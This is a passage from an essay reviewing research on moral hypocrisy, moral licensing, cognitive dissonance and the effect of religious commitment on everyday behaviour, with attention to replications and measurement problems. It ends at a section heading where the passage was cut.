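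However, the mirror had this effect only when the experimenters had mentioned fairness beforehand. Otherwise, students who faced the mirror behaved less morally and adjusted their standards to match. Sie reports that four of them said the most moral choice was to take the better task themselves, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

If the mirror effect is real, these students cared about more than what others thought of them, because a mirror doesn't let anyone else see what they did. But the groups in these experiments were often small, and related findings have held up badly. Sie mentions research in which pictures of eyes influenced moral behavior, but when Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled experiments on watching eyes and generosity, they found no overall effect.

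### Fooling others or fooling oneself

Batson thinks that people who cheat with the coin partly deceive themselves, as Trivers's theory would predict. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, think that the cheaters know what they are doing and are managing the impression they make. Their three studies, with 256 people, were based on the dictator game. People's actions did not match what they said, and they divided the money differently when the choice affected what they earned.

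The most informative result comes from their third study, in which people were willing to let a coin determine the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. Someone who sincerely meant to accept the outcome wouldn't need that option, so these people seem to have planned for possible cheating before the coin landed. They might still have persuaded themselves afterwards that they had been fair. Batson's ratings can't show whether they did, because a cheater who tells an experimenter that her decision was moderately moral may be deceiving the experimenter rather than herself.

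Lönnqvist and colleagues also found that people who valued conformity were more likely to act hypocritically, which suggests a wish to look good to others. People who valued universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, were more likely to act with integrity. Unlike in Batson's experiments, what people professed predicted how they behaved when they could cheat. Universalism is also closer to a life project than a general sense of responsibility is. However, the samples were again small.

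An earlier version of *Moral hypocrisy* includes a fourth study, bringing the total to 320 people. In that study, hypocrisy declined once people were aware of how common it was. If people only aimed to be as good as their peers, as Schwitzgebel suggests, learning that others cheat should have made them behave worse. Impression management could explain the decline, because flipping a coin no longer looks fair once everyone knows that the people who flip it cheat. But hypocrisy can decline either because people become fairer or because they just stop pretending.

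### Do cheaters care about morality?

Sie argues that Batson's findings show how much people care about morality. She begins by doubting that taking the better task was wrong. If two people kneel at the same moment to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both notice an expensive-looking bracelet on the ground, it seems natural to give each an equal chance at it. But if one gets there earlier and sees it alone, most people wouldn't expect that person to toss a coin with whoever arrives next. Batson's students were more like the early arrival, since they had the choice to themselves and never met the other participant. When they gave themselves low ratings, they may have meant only that a more generous person would have acted differently.

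On this reading, it is surprising that the coin had any influence. The experimenters merely described a principle as the fair one, and half of the students flipped the coin, though many might have rejected the principle on reflection. Sie concludes that people care so much about acting morally that some deceive themselves about whether they have done so.

This is a good defense of the students who took the better task openly. It works less well for those who flipped a coin, lost and took the better task anyway, because nobody had made them flip. If Lönnqvist and colleagues are right that such people know what they are doing, these students may care about little beyond looking moral. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) also counts against Sie's conclusion. Sixty-one people chose whether to earn more money by giving a stranger more electric shocks. At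 least a week later, they rated how blameworthy someone else was for making the same harmful choices. Many blamed others for what they had done themselves, and those who did this more were less motivated to help others.

Batson himself found signs that some students sincerely wanted to be fair. In an experiment that Sie describes, students could ask the experimenter to flip the coin for them, which removed any chance to cheat. Of those who decided to use the coin, 80% let the experimenter flip it. When the experimenters told another group that poor performance on the dull task would bring mild but uncomfortable shocks, that share dropped to 25%, and half of the students simply gave themselves the better task. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Elizabeth Thompson call this overpowered integrity, meaning that people intend to be moral but give up when they see what they would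 lose by it.

Batson and Thompson write that setting morality aside whenever it requires a personal sacrifice is "tantamount to having no real principles at all". That is too harsh on the students who asked the experimenter to flip the coin. They accepted an even chance of a dull task they could easily have avoided, so their principle mattered to them, though less than avoiding shocks did. However, the experimenter could see them ask, so they may have accepted that chance to look fair.

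The evidence that hypocrisy extends to groups is weaker and mixed. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported in 2007 that people excuse unfairness in members of their own group more readily than in outsiders, even when the groups are arbitrary. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024) repeated the study online with 610 Americans and adapted it for 606 Democrats and Republicans. The original results did not replicate, though people did favor their own side in the arbitrary groups and judged the other side more harshly in the political ones.

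### Whether a good deed licenses a bad one

If people mainly want a good reputation, they should be able to relax once they have one. Moral licensing, an idea Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made prominent in 2001, means behaving worse after a good deed than one would have without it. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) describes one of their experiments. Participants who had the chance to pick a Black woman for an imaginary job were then more willing than the others to prefer a White man for a second job.

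This preference isn't obviously immoral. Ethan Meyers, who reviewed a plan to repeat the experiment, pointed out that Monin and Miller hadn't tested whether an earlier choice changes how people interpret the later one. Xiao, Li and colleagues carried out that plan with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024). They found almost no effect on preferences about ethnicity (d = 0.02 to 0.08) and an effect in the opposite direction on preferences about gender. A large replication of another Monin and Miller experiment did find licensing, but the effect was much smaller than in the original (d = 0.15, compared with 0.87).

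*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants, about 81 per study, and found an average effect of d = 0.31. A study with 40 people in each of two groups would detect an effect of that size only a little over a quarter of the time, so if most studies that small report an effect, many failed studies are probably missing. The review did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to repeat an experiment in which people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity. All three attempts failed, including one with 940 people (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*).

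Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected the average licensing effect for missing studies in two ways. One method gave d = 0.18 and the other gave d = −0.05, which indicates no licensing. They suspect that the first estimate is too high and that the second may be too low.

According to Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, the earlier reviews were also flawed because they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. This left out most of the research in which one good deed leads to another. In a 1979 experiment, for example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds of research, covering 217 effects and 31,242 people. They found reliable licensing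 only when researchers measured bad behavior afterwards, such as cheating (g = 0.25). When researchers followed a small request for help with a larger one, people became more helpful (g = 0.44).

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, avoided the problem of missing studies by choosing published experiments at random and running them again online, with samples two and a half times as large. They tested 25 findings:

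| | Licensing | Consistency | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 73% | 4% | 24% |
| Replications | 8% | 20% | 72% |

### The difference an audience makes

One reason for these failures may be that participants in online experiments are usually alone. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) sorted 115 experiments with 21,770 participants by whether anyone could see what the participants did. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was g = 0.51 when people knew someone was observing them and −0.01 when nobody was.

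The estimate for observed participants is uncertain because it comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and the plausible range runs from zero to 0.79. Observation also may not have caused the difference, since Rotella and colleagues compared existing experiments that differed in many other ways. The finding that licensing is absent in private is based on far more data, and Donnelly's online replications are consistent with it.

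An effect of zero in private means that having done a good deed makes no difference to what people do next, and they may behave badly either way. This still supports the governance view, because a project's small effects couldn't add up if each good act excused a bad one. The case for that view would be stronger still if acting on a project strengthened it. The best evidence that it does comes from the experiments with small and large requests, but someone is usually there to ask, so people may be helping in order to seem consistent.

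The results on observation fit a version of the story view in which people manage their reputations and can do a little less once others think well of them. They don't fit the version in which people use good deeds to reassure themselves, because then licensing should also occur when people are alone. Lönnqvist and colleagues' coin experiment also supports the reputation version.

Defenders of the partial view may need to revise their condition about audiences. Research on goals suggests that people act on their projects more when others can see them. But if Rotella and colleagues are right, an audience may encourage a first good deed and then make the next one less likely. Someone who announces a large donation in January could be less generous in February than if nobody had heard about it. Defenders should therefore predict how an audience affects a series of acts, not just the first.

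### Separating a weak wish to be good from a wish to look good

In Batson's experiments, people with a weak but sincere wish to be fair and people who only want to look fair would often do the same thing. Both might flip the coin, lose and take the better task anyway. An experiment can separate them by offering a choice that appeals to only one group.

Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger hearing about the game. Refusing the offer is better both for a purely selfish person, who can keep the whole $10, and for someone who wants to be fair, who can share it. More than a quarter of participants took the $9. Almost nobody did when the stranger wouldn't have known where any money came from. Many people evidently pay to avoid looking selfish, or to avoid disappointing someone who expects a share.

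*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) describes a version of Batson's experiment that shows researchers exactly who cheated. The 211 students could use a computerized draw that always gave them the worse task, so any student who used the draw and then reported having the better task had overridden the result.

Starting from a private draw with a clear result and a long, dull task, researchers could randomly vary one feature at a time. The motives lead to different predictions about how often people will override the draw:

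| Change | Weak wish to be fair | Wish to look fair to others | Wish to look fair to oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dull task becomes much shorter | Less often | About as often | Less often |
| The other participant will see the result | About as often | Much less often | About as often |
| The result becomes easy to misread | About as often | About as often | More often |

Batson's labeled coin was an early test of the last row. The labels made the coin's result harder to misread, but students still favored themselves. This is evidence against a wish to look fair to oneself, or at least against the idea that people satisfy that wish by misreading the coin. The first row matters most for the governance view. If people became much fairer in private as the dull task got shorter, that would be evidence that they valued fairness itself, provided the coin's result was too clear for them to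 fool themselves about it.

Most people have a mixture of these motives, so researchers would be estimating how strong each one is. They would also need participants who differ in what they profess, since Batson's were students who had turned up for a psychology experiment. They could recruit human rights lawyers who say they live for justice, and tax lawyers of the same age and income who don't. If the two groups override a private draw equally often, even when the dull task takes only five minutes, the human rights lawyers' project doesn't extend to being fair to a stranger in small things, though it could still explain why they took the job.

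## Whether people reconcile conflicting commitments or keep them apart

Suppose one of those human rights lawyers overrides the draw. She believes in justice but has just cheated a stranger. She might be fairer next time, decide that a dull task is too trivial to matter, or never compare what she did with what she believes. If inconsistency is painful, reflection should push people toward goals that fit together, and over the years a life project could direct the rest of their conduct. If it isn't painful, or if people can easily relieve the pain, their commitments can stay in conflict for a lifetime.

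Even a strong push toward consistency wouldn't always favor the project, though. The lawyer would also be consistent if she cared less about justice.

### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. Two thoughts are dissonant, in his sense, if the opposite of one follows from the other. The discomfort is greater when the thoughts matter more, and psychologists often write its size as a ratio:

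M = D/(D + C)

Dissonance is D/(D + C), where D is the total importance of the thoughts that conflict with an act or belief and C is the total importance of those that support it. Suppose Kalmus, the climate scientist, gave a weight of 6 to the thought that flying harms the climate and 2 to the thought that his career required it. His dissonance about flying would be 6/8 = 0.75. He could eliminate it by giving up flying, as he eventually did. But he could also have kept flying and lowered it to 6/12 = 0.5 by adding a justification with a weight of 4, such as that his talks changed people's minds.

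Festinger expected people to change whatever is easiest to change, which is often their attitude, since nobody can undo a past act. He and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959 on male students at Stanford University, who spent an hour on deliberately boring work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 or $20 (over $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. Later, an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable they had really found it, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 among those who hadn't been asked to praise the work, −0.05 among those paid $20, and 1.35 among those paid $1.

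Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students who lied for $1 had no such excuse and eased their discomfort by deciding that the work hadn't been so bad. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that discomfort wasn't needed to explain the result. If people learn their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, as an outsider would, then a student who has praised a task for $1 will conclude that he probably liked it. The result is also fragile, because the analysis included only 20 students per group.

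In these experiments people's attitudes move toward their conduct, the opposite of what the governance view implies. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues found conduct moving toward attitudes instead. Students who recorded a speech in favor of condoms, and then recalled times they hadn't used them, were much more likely than other students to buy condoms afterwards. Reminding people of their own hypocrisy may therefore change what they do. But the groups had only about 18 students each, and buying condoms in a laboratory is easy.

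### Writing against one's own view

Later experimenters mostly replaced the money with a choice. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion and reminded some that they could refuse. Students who choose to write the essay have no one else to blame, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 students at 39 labs in 19 countries. In most labs, two groups wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which students generally oppose. A third group suggested other topics for the university to look into. After exclusions, the main comparison covered 3,822 students:

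| | Support for the policy (1–9) | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Felt uncomfortable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded they could refuse | 2.60 | 6.50 | 2.13 |
| Argued for it, told to do so | 2.66 | 4.44 | 2.16 |
| Wrote on other topics, reminded they could refuse | 2.14 | 6.91 | 1.87 |

Arguing for the policy made students slightly more favorable to it (d = 0.26), but being free to refuse made no difference (d = −0.03). The 1983 experiment being replicated had ten people per group and an effect of d = 2.40.

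In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the first result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. The support is weak because students who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them convincing. They did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group, as Festinger would expect. But among students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt worst ended up least favorable to it, and discomfort did not explain the change in attitude. This isn't decisive evidence against the theory, since students who hated the policy most may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade.

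Defenders of the theory mostly dispute the result about choice. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue, in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they should have changed their attitudes too. They also question the choice to replicate a 1983 article in which only one of two experiments had shown the predicted change. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the data and found that students who argued for the policy changed their attitudes only if they reported feeling free.

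Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that in nine earlier studies the students with less choice had felt even freer, yet researchers had taken those studies as support for the theory. They point out that Pauer's result is a correlation. Students with strong opinions may feel less free when they have to argue against them and also be less likely to change their minds. Another problem for the critics is that the reminder raised students' sense of freedom by two points on a nine-point scale. If feeling free causes attitudes to change, the students who got the reminder should have changed at least somewhat more.

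Sleegers and colleagues also looked at about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Critics had suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues give a reply that also matters for life projects: if such a task could weaken the effect, dissonance would vanish from most of daily life, since people are almost always in the middle of something else.

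### The flood that didn't come

The most famous evidence for dissonance comes from outside the laboratory. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a flood on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the saucers failed to come, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters now sought them out. They concluded that committed believers who have one another's support may respond to disproof by looking for converts, because each new convert makes the belief seem more plausible.

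Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box, and argues that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the researchers' own notes describe members working hard to win over five teenage visitors. After the prophecy failed, the group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither describe nor defend the prophecy.

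Kelly also shows how much the researchers interfered. Riecken played along with Martin's belief that he had a special spiritual rank. When the saucers didn't come, he pressed members to admit failure and belittled Martin's first explanation. He then went outside and told Laughead that his own faith was weakening. Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt". Martin wrote the message about the canceled flood only after Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials for one of the members.

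After this, the book can't serve as evidence of how believers behave when left alone. It is less clear whether Kelly has shown that belief died. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly anticipated this objection, arguing that belief in UFOs was common in their circle and that only belief in the specific prophecy counts. That standard is fair for testing Festinger's claim but narrow for studying life projects. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the prediction but kept the project, later traveling to Latin America to study messages from space. Laughead also reinterpreted the prophecy when he suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, which is one of the responses dissonance theory predicts.

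The Harmon-Joneses add that Festinger never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after disproof, or stay stronger forever. They cite a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, who later ran the coin-flip studies, in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then believed more firmly in his divinity. *Moral Dissonance Cognitive Dissonance and the Measles*, from Ethics Unwrapped, describes Mennonites in Texas whose opposition to vaccines hardened after a measles outbreak killed two of their children. Distrust of officials could explain this as well as discomfort could. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team illustrate their own theory, since they responded to a failed prediction by winning converts to the theory. But Kelly says they knew their claims were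 false, which would make their response ordinary deceit rather than an example of the theory.

### Other failed prophecies

Scholars of religion have long disagreed about what usually happens to groups whose predictions fail. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that a prediction is only one support among many for a group's faith, and that members usually save a failed prediction by deciding that it came true invisibly. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, a 64-year-old English prophet, announced that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. She died without having a baby. A disciple said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed.

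In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly answers that scholars mostly study groups that survived, because those are easier to find. Of five groups that Melton counted as survivors, he says, two broke up immediately, one lost many members and the fate of another cannot be verified. In the recorded cases, the group most often ended. Groups that took their prophecies from an accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

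Kelly's other cases are more mixed than his title suggests. Members of a Baha'i sect entered fallout shelters on April 29, 1980, expecting a nuclear war to kill a third of humanity within an hour. The sect lost members and enthusiasm when the war didn't come, but it lasted long enough for Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) to title their study of it *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. Failed predictions also hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses, yet they now number in the millions. Overall, the evidence counts against the idea that failed predictions make groups recruit harder. It doesn't show that people then abandon the larger project, and those who leave a group may still believe much of its creed.

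### Separate compartments

Compartmentalization means keeping conflicting commitments apart, so that each is active only in its own setting. A manager might be scrupulously honest with friends and mislead customers at work without comparing the two. On Festinger's theory, this could go on for years, because conflicting thoughts don't produce discomfort if the person never considers them together.

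The psychologist Carolyn Showers has studied whether people similarly separate their positive and negative traits when they think about themselves. She gives participants cards with positive and negative traits and asks them to sort the cards into groups that describe different sides of their lives. Ruth, the doctor, might put "patient" and "hardworking" under "at the hospital" and "irritable" and "selfish" under "at home". Showers calls this a compartmentalized self. In an integrated self, each group contains both positive and negative traits.

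In 1992 Showers reported that people who compartmentalize, keeping their good and bad traits in separate sides of themselves, had higher self-esteem and less depression if the positive sides were the important ones, and did worse if the negative sides were. In later work with Virgil Zeigler-Hill, she found that compartmentalized people's self-esteem was also less stable. Keeping the bad parts separate can therefore be comfortable, at least while a person's circumstances bring out the good ones. But Showers measures how people sort their traits, not whether their commitments conflict. Ruth could know that she is selfish at home and want to change.

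Cristine Legare, a psychologist who studies how beliefs develop, has looked at people who hold two explanations of the same event. For a 2008 paper, she and Susan Gelman interviewed 366 children and adults in two South African communities that had both Western medicine and traditional healers. Most people accepted biological explanations of illnesses such as AIDS, but many also accepted witchcraft as a cause. Learning the biology didn't end the belief in witchcraft, which was common among adults too.

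Some people used biology to explain some cases and witchcraft to explain others, which is close to compartmentalization. Others mentioned both without saying how they fit together. A third group combined them, for instance by saying that a virus causes AIDS but a witch can lead someone to an infected partner. Biology then explains how the person fell ill, and witchcraft explains why it was this person and not a neighbor. So an outside observer can see a contradiction that the believer has already resolved. The same may be true of commitments. For example, Hayhoe's flights look inconsistent with her concern about the climate until she explains whom she is flying to meet.

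### How loosely political opinions fit together

The best-known evidence that most people don't organize their beliefs around a creed comes from politics. In a 1964 essay, the American political scientist Philip Converse examined how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, a property he called constraint. The average association between opinions on different domestic issues was .53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 and .23 among the public. Fewer than one in eight people in a 1956 survey used anything like an ideology to judge parties and candidates. Many also gave different answers to the same question when interviewers came back two years later, and Converse concluded that on some issues most people had no real opinion.

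Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey questions could produce much of this instability even if people's opinions were stable. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged answers to many questions on the same subject and found that opinions then looked far more stable and consistent, which supported Achen's argument. The reasoning is the same as for adding up many religious acts. But Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney (2019) found that, even after correcting for measurement error, people who knew which positions the parties group together had much more stable views than people who didn't. They estimated that only about 20–40% of the public hold stable views on prominent issues.

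Opinions can be loosely connected without conflicting. Logic doesn't require someone who wants lower taxes to oppose abortion, and Converse himself thought people mostly learn such combinations of views from others. A candidate's opinions may fit together because the party demands it, even if the candidate has reflected little on them. Still, Converse's results count against the assumption that holding several political opinions creates steady pressure to unify them, since for many people that pressure seems too weak to notice.

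### How many conflicts people resolve

None of these researchers estimated what share of a person's conflicts end in a resolution. The replication by Vaidis and colleagues only indicates how far writing one short essay shifts people's opinions. Students who freely argued for the unpopular policy began at 1.60 on the nine-point scale, 3.4 points below neutral. They moved about half a point more than the students who wrote on other topics, or roughly a sixth of the way to neutral. Their opinions remained far from what they had written, though few of them probably saw a five-minute essay as a commitment that needed reconciling.

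Researchers could measure the share by asking people to list their main commitments and say which ones they think conflict. Years later, they could check what had become of each conflict, using records of conduct where possible. Some people will have changed what they do, as Kalmus did, and some will have given up or weakened the creed. Others will have found a justification for continuing with both, or stopped thinking about the conflict. A justification may be sound, as Hayhoe's may be, so researchers would need to check what the person does when it no longer applies.

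The governance view predicts that people will usually change their conduct to fit the project, especially if they think about the conflict often. If they usually revise or drop the project instead, that would support the story view. On the partial view, many conflicts should last until people face both commitments in the same setting, for example when the manager who misleads customers all day has to sell to a friend.

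## Whether religious commitment changes everyday behavior

Most religions have teachings about work, money, food, sex and strangers, and many hold a weekly service to remind members of them. If the manager who misleads customers is religious, he should therefore find it harder to keep his work and his friendships apart. Believers can keep a faith for years after its prophecies fail, but that doesn't show how they treat coworkers day to day. Religion is one of the few life projects for which researchers have some randomized evidence.

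### Claimed and recorded attendance

In surveys, about 22% of Americans say they attend worship services weekly. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location records from about 2.1 million smartphones and found that only 5% did. He counted people as weekly attenders if their phones entered a place of worship on that religion's main day of worship in at least 36 of 47 weeks, so they could still miss about one service a month. When he counted visits on any day, which would include preschool drop-offs at a church, the figure rose to 9%.

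The researcher Lyman Stone objected that people leave their phones at home and that coverage inside churches may be poor. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, Pope (2024) accepts that these problems are real but thinks they are smaller than Stone does. In a survey Pope ran, 87% of people who attend services said they always or almost always take their phones. His phone-based method estimated baseball crowds almost exactly but undercounted basketball crowds by about 30%.

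With a strict cutoff, a few unrecorded visits can keep someone from counting as a weekly attender. Someone who went to church 40 times but left the phone at home for five of those visits would show only 35 and wouldn't count. However, the share of weekly attenders stayed at 5% when Pope kept only the phones he could track most closely, so gaps in the signal probably don't explain most of the difference.

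The difference between what people say and what they do is also smaller when one counts everyone who attends in a typical week. Pope estimates that about 14% of Americans do. In a government survey that asks people how they spent the previous day, which gives them less reason to exaggerate, 19% report attending services on a typical Sunday. The phone records also show 21% of people attending at least 11 times in the 47 weeks, close to the 22% who say they go weekly. Many of those who say "weekly" may therefore be exaggerating but still going once or twice a month, in which case their religion does affect how they spend some of their Sundays.

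How much people exaggerate their church attendance varies by religious group. Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024) reports that the number of people who say they attend weekly is about three times the number who do among Latter-day Saints, and four times among Protestants. The sociologist Philip Brenner, whose work Christianity Today (2021) describes, studies such errors by asking people why they answered as they did. He thinks many people hear a question about attendance as a question about what kind of person they are. The nonvoters in Ansolabehere and Hersh's survey who said they had voted may have heard the question about voting the same way.

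Pope could see where else the phones went. The table gives the share of people who visited each kind of place at least once in the eleven months.

| | Never attend | Attend at least monthly | Attend weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | 37% | 34% | 28% |
| Liquor store | 46% | 42% | 39% |
| Strip club | 2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Tobacco store | 60% | 62% | 61% |

Frequent attenders avoid three of the four, though more than a quarter of them visited a casino. Pope warns against reading these figures as effects of religion, because he couldn't observe age and sex, and frequent attenders may differ from other people in both. If they are older and more often women, they would probably visit fewer strip clubs whatever they believed.

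### Ordinary kindness

*Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, 2024) is the largest summary of research on how religiosity relates to helping, giving and honesty. It combined 701 results covering 811,663 people and found an average correlation of r = .13 between religiosity and prosocial behavior (behavior that benefits others). The correlation was .15 when people reported their own behavior and .06 when researchers observed it. If half of people are classed as more religious and half as more helpful, an r of .06 means 53 in 100 of the more religious are among the more helpful, compared with 47 in 100 of the rest.

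Kelly and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference between .15 and .06:

- Laboratory tasks may fail to capture the good that religious people do.
- Religious people may overstate how good they are.
- People who like to present themselves well may overstate both their religiosity and their kindness.

The first explanation is more plausible than it may look. A laboratory task usually records a single act, while a survey often asks about conduct in general, and religiosity can correlate weakly with each act but more strongly with the total of many. If it correlates at .06 with each of ten acts, and the acts correlate at .05 with one another, it will correlate at about .16 with their total. So the two figures could both be accurate. But religious people overstate how often they attend services, and they may well overstate their kindness too.

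A study of many everyday acts should help decide between these explanations. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and contacted them by smartphone. According to UIC Today's *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds*, participants received five prompts a day for three days, asking about any moral or immoral act they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about in the past hour. Religious and nonreligious people did not differ in how likely they were to report doing something moral or immoral, or in the quality of those acts, but religious people reported more pride and gratitude after good deeds, and more guilt, embarrassment and disgust after bad ones.

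Because participants reported their own acts, religious people could have made themselves look better, but they didn't. They may exaggerate less about the past hour than about their lives in general. The result is hard to reconcile with a large effect of religion on ordinary kindness, but a moderate effect is still possible because participants decided for themselves what counted as moral. A devout person with high standards might report speaking sharply to a child as a wrong, when someone else wouldn't think to mention it. Three days are also too few to capture rare acts, such as a large yearly donation.

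*Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2025) combined 39 dictator-game experiments and found believers marginally more generous. *Religion and Cooperation across the Globe* (Valencia Caicedo, Dohmen and Pondorfer, 2023) used survey data from about 75,500 people in 71 countries and found that members of the large world religions scored higher on altruism, trust and willingness to return favors than nonreligious people in the same country. The link was weaker where state institutions were stronger. Courts and police may partly substitute for religion in encouraging cooperation, but the data are correlations and can't rule out other differences between countries.

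### Changing people's religion by lot

Kind people may be drawn to religion, so even an accurate correlation wouldn't show that faith makes people kind. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018), in *Randomizing Religion*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment on classes that International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity, runs for very poor households in the Philippines. The full program had 15 weekly meetings, with half an hour each on Christian teaching, health and earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned 320 communities to receive the whole program, only the Christian part, only the other two parts, or nothing. This let them measure the effect of the Christian part by comparing communities that got it with those that didn't.

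About six months after the Christian classes ended, 6,276 households gave usable interviews. People invited to the classes scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on most measures of religiosity. Their household incomes were 9.2% higher, or about $8.60 a month, although they didn't work more hours or report spending more. The classes taught that everyday work is a sacred ministry, and those invited were more likely to call themselves hard workers who finish what they begin.

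The classes had no clear effect on how people treated others. Those invited to them didn't trust people more, take part in more community activities or give more meals to neighbors. They also didn't go to church significantly more often. The control group reported going about 40 times a year, and the classes added roughly one visit.

Some of these answers are probably inflated. Bryan and colleagues used an anonymous counting method like Koller and colleagues' and estimated that 56% of the control group had read or listened to the Bible in the past week. Across the whole sample, direct questions gave a figure about 22 percentage points higher than the anonymous method did. People invited to the Christian classes exaggerated about as much as the rest, so the exaggeration may not have distorted the comparison between the two groups, though the estimates are imprecise.

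By thirty months, the researchers no longer found a difference in religious intensity, or a gain in income when they combined all four groups. But people who had been invited to the Christian classes were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic, and somewhat more likely to call themselves Protestant. This change in what people called themselves lasted longer than the rise in religious intensity, as someone who holds the story view would expect.

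However, the trial is a weak test of the governance view. Only about 2% of the people interviewed said they weren't religious at all, so the classes made believers slightly more devout for a while. A lifetime of faith could still have a large effect on someone's kindness, even if raising their religiosity by a tenth of a standard deviation has little effect.

The Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca that Islam requires of those who can afford it, is a stronger experience. Pakistan allocates most of its government visas by lottery. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009) interviewed 1,605 applicants for the January 2006 Hajj, including both winners and losers of the lottery. Nearly all the winners went, and 11% of the losers went by other means.

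Five to eight months later, the pilgrimage had raised regular prayer in a mosque by 26%. It had also nearly doubled the share of people who regularly fasted outside the obligatory month of Ramadan, to about 9%. Pilgrims were less likely to use amulets, a local custom. They were 22% more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and the share who said that Osama bin Laden's goals were wrong rose from 6.8% to 13.1%.

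Clingingsmith and colleagues think that meeting Muslims from other countries caused much of the change in attitudes. Pilgrims who had traveled in smaller groups, and so probably mixed more with strangers, tended to change more on some of these questions. Pilgrims' opinion of Indonesians, the foreign pilgrims they saw most often apart from Saudis, improved the most. If this is right, their faith affected their tolerance indirectly, by sending them somewhere they would not otherwise have gone.

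These are all self-reports, though. Pilgrims were more likely than the others to say that people regarded them as religious, which may have made it awkward to admit to missing prayers. Clingingsmith and colleagues call for further research on what pilgrims do.

Other economists have studied events that kept people away from church. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman (2008) studied American states that repealed laws against Sunday shopping, which gave churches new competition. According to Bryan and colleagues, they concluded that taking part in religion reduces drinking and drug use. Drinking and drug use rose after repeal among people who had been religious, so easier access to shops isn't enough to explain the increase. Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2015) studied places where scandals involving Catholic clergy had reduced participation, and found evidence that participation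 increases charitable giving. Scandals could also reduce giving for other reasons, such as distrust of the organizations that collect the money.

### Sundays, prayer calls and a man in a doorway

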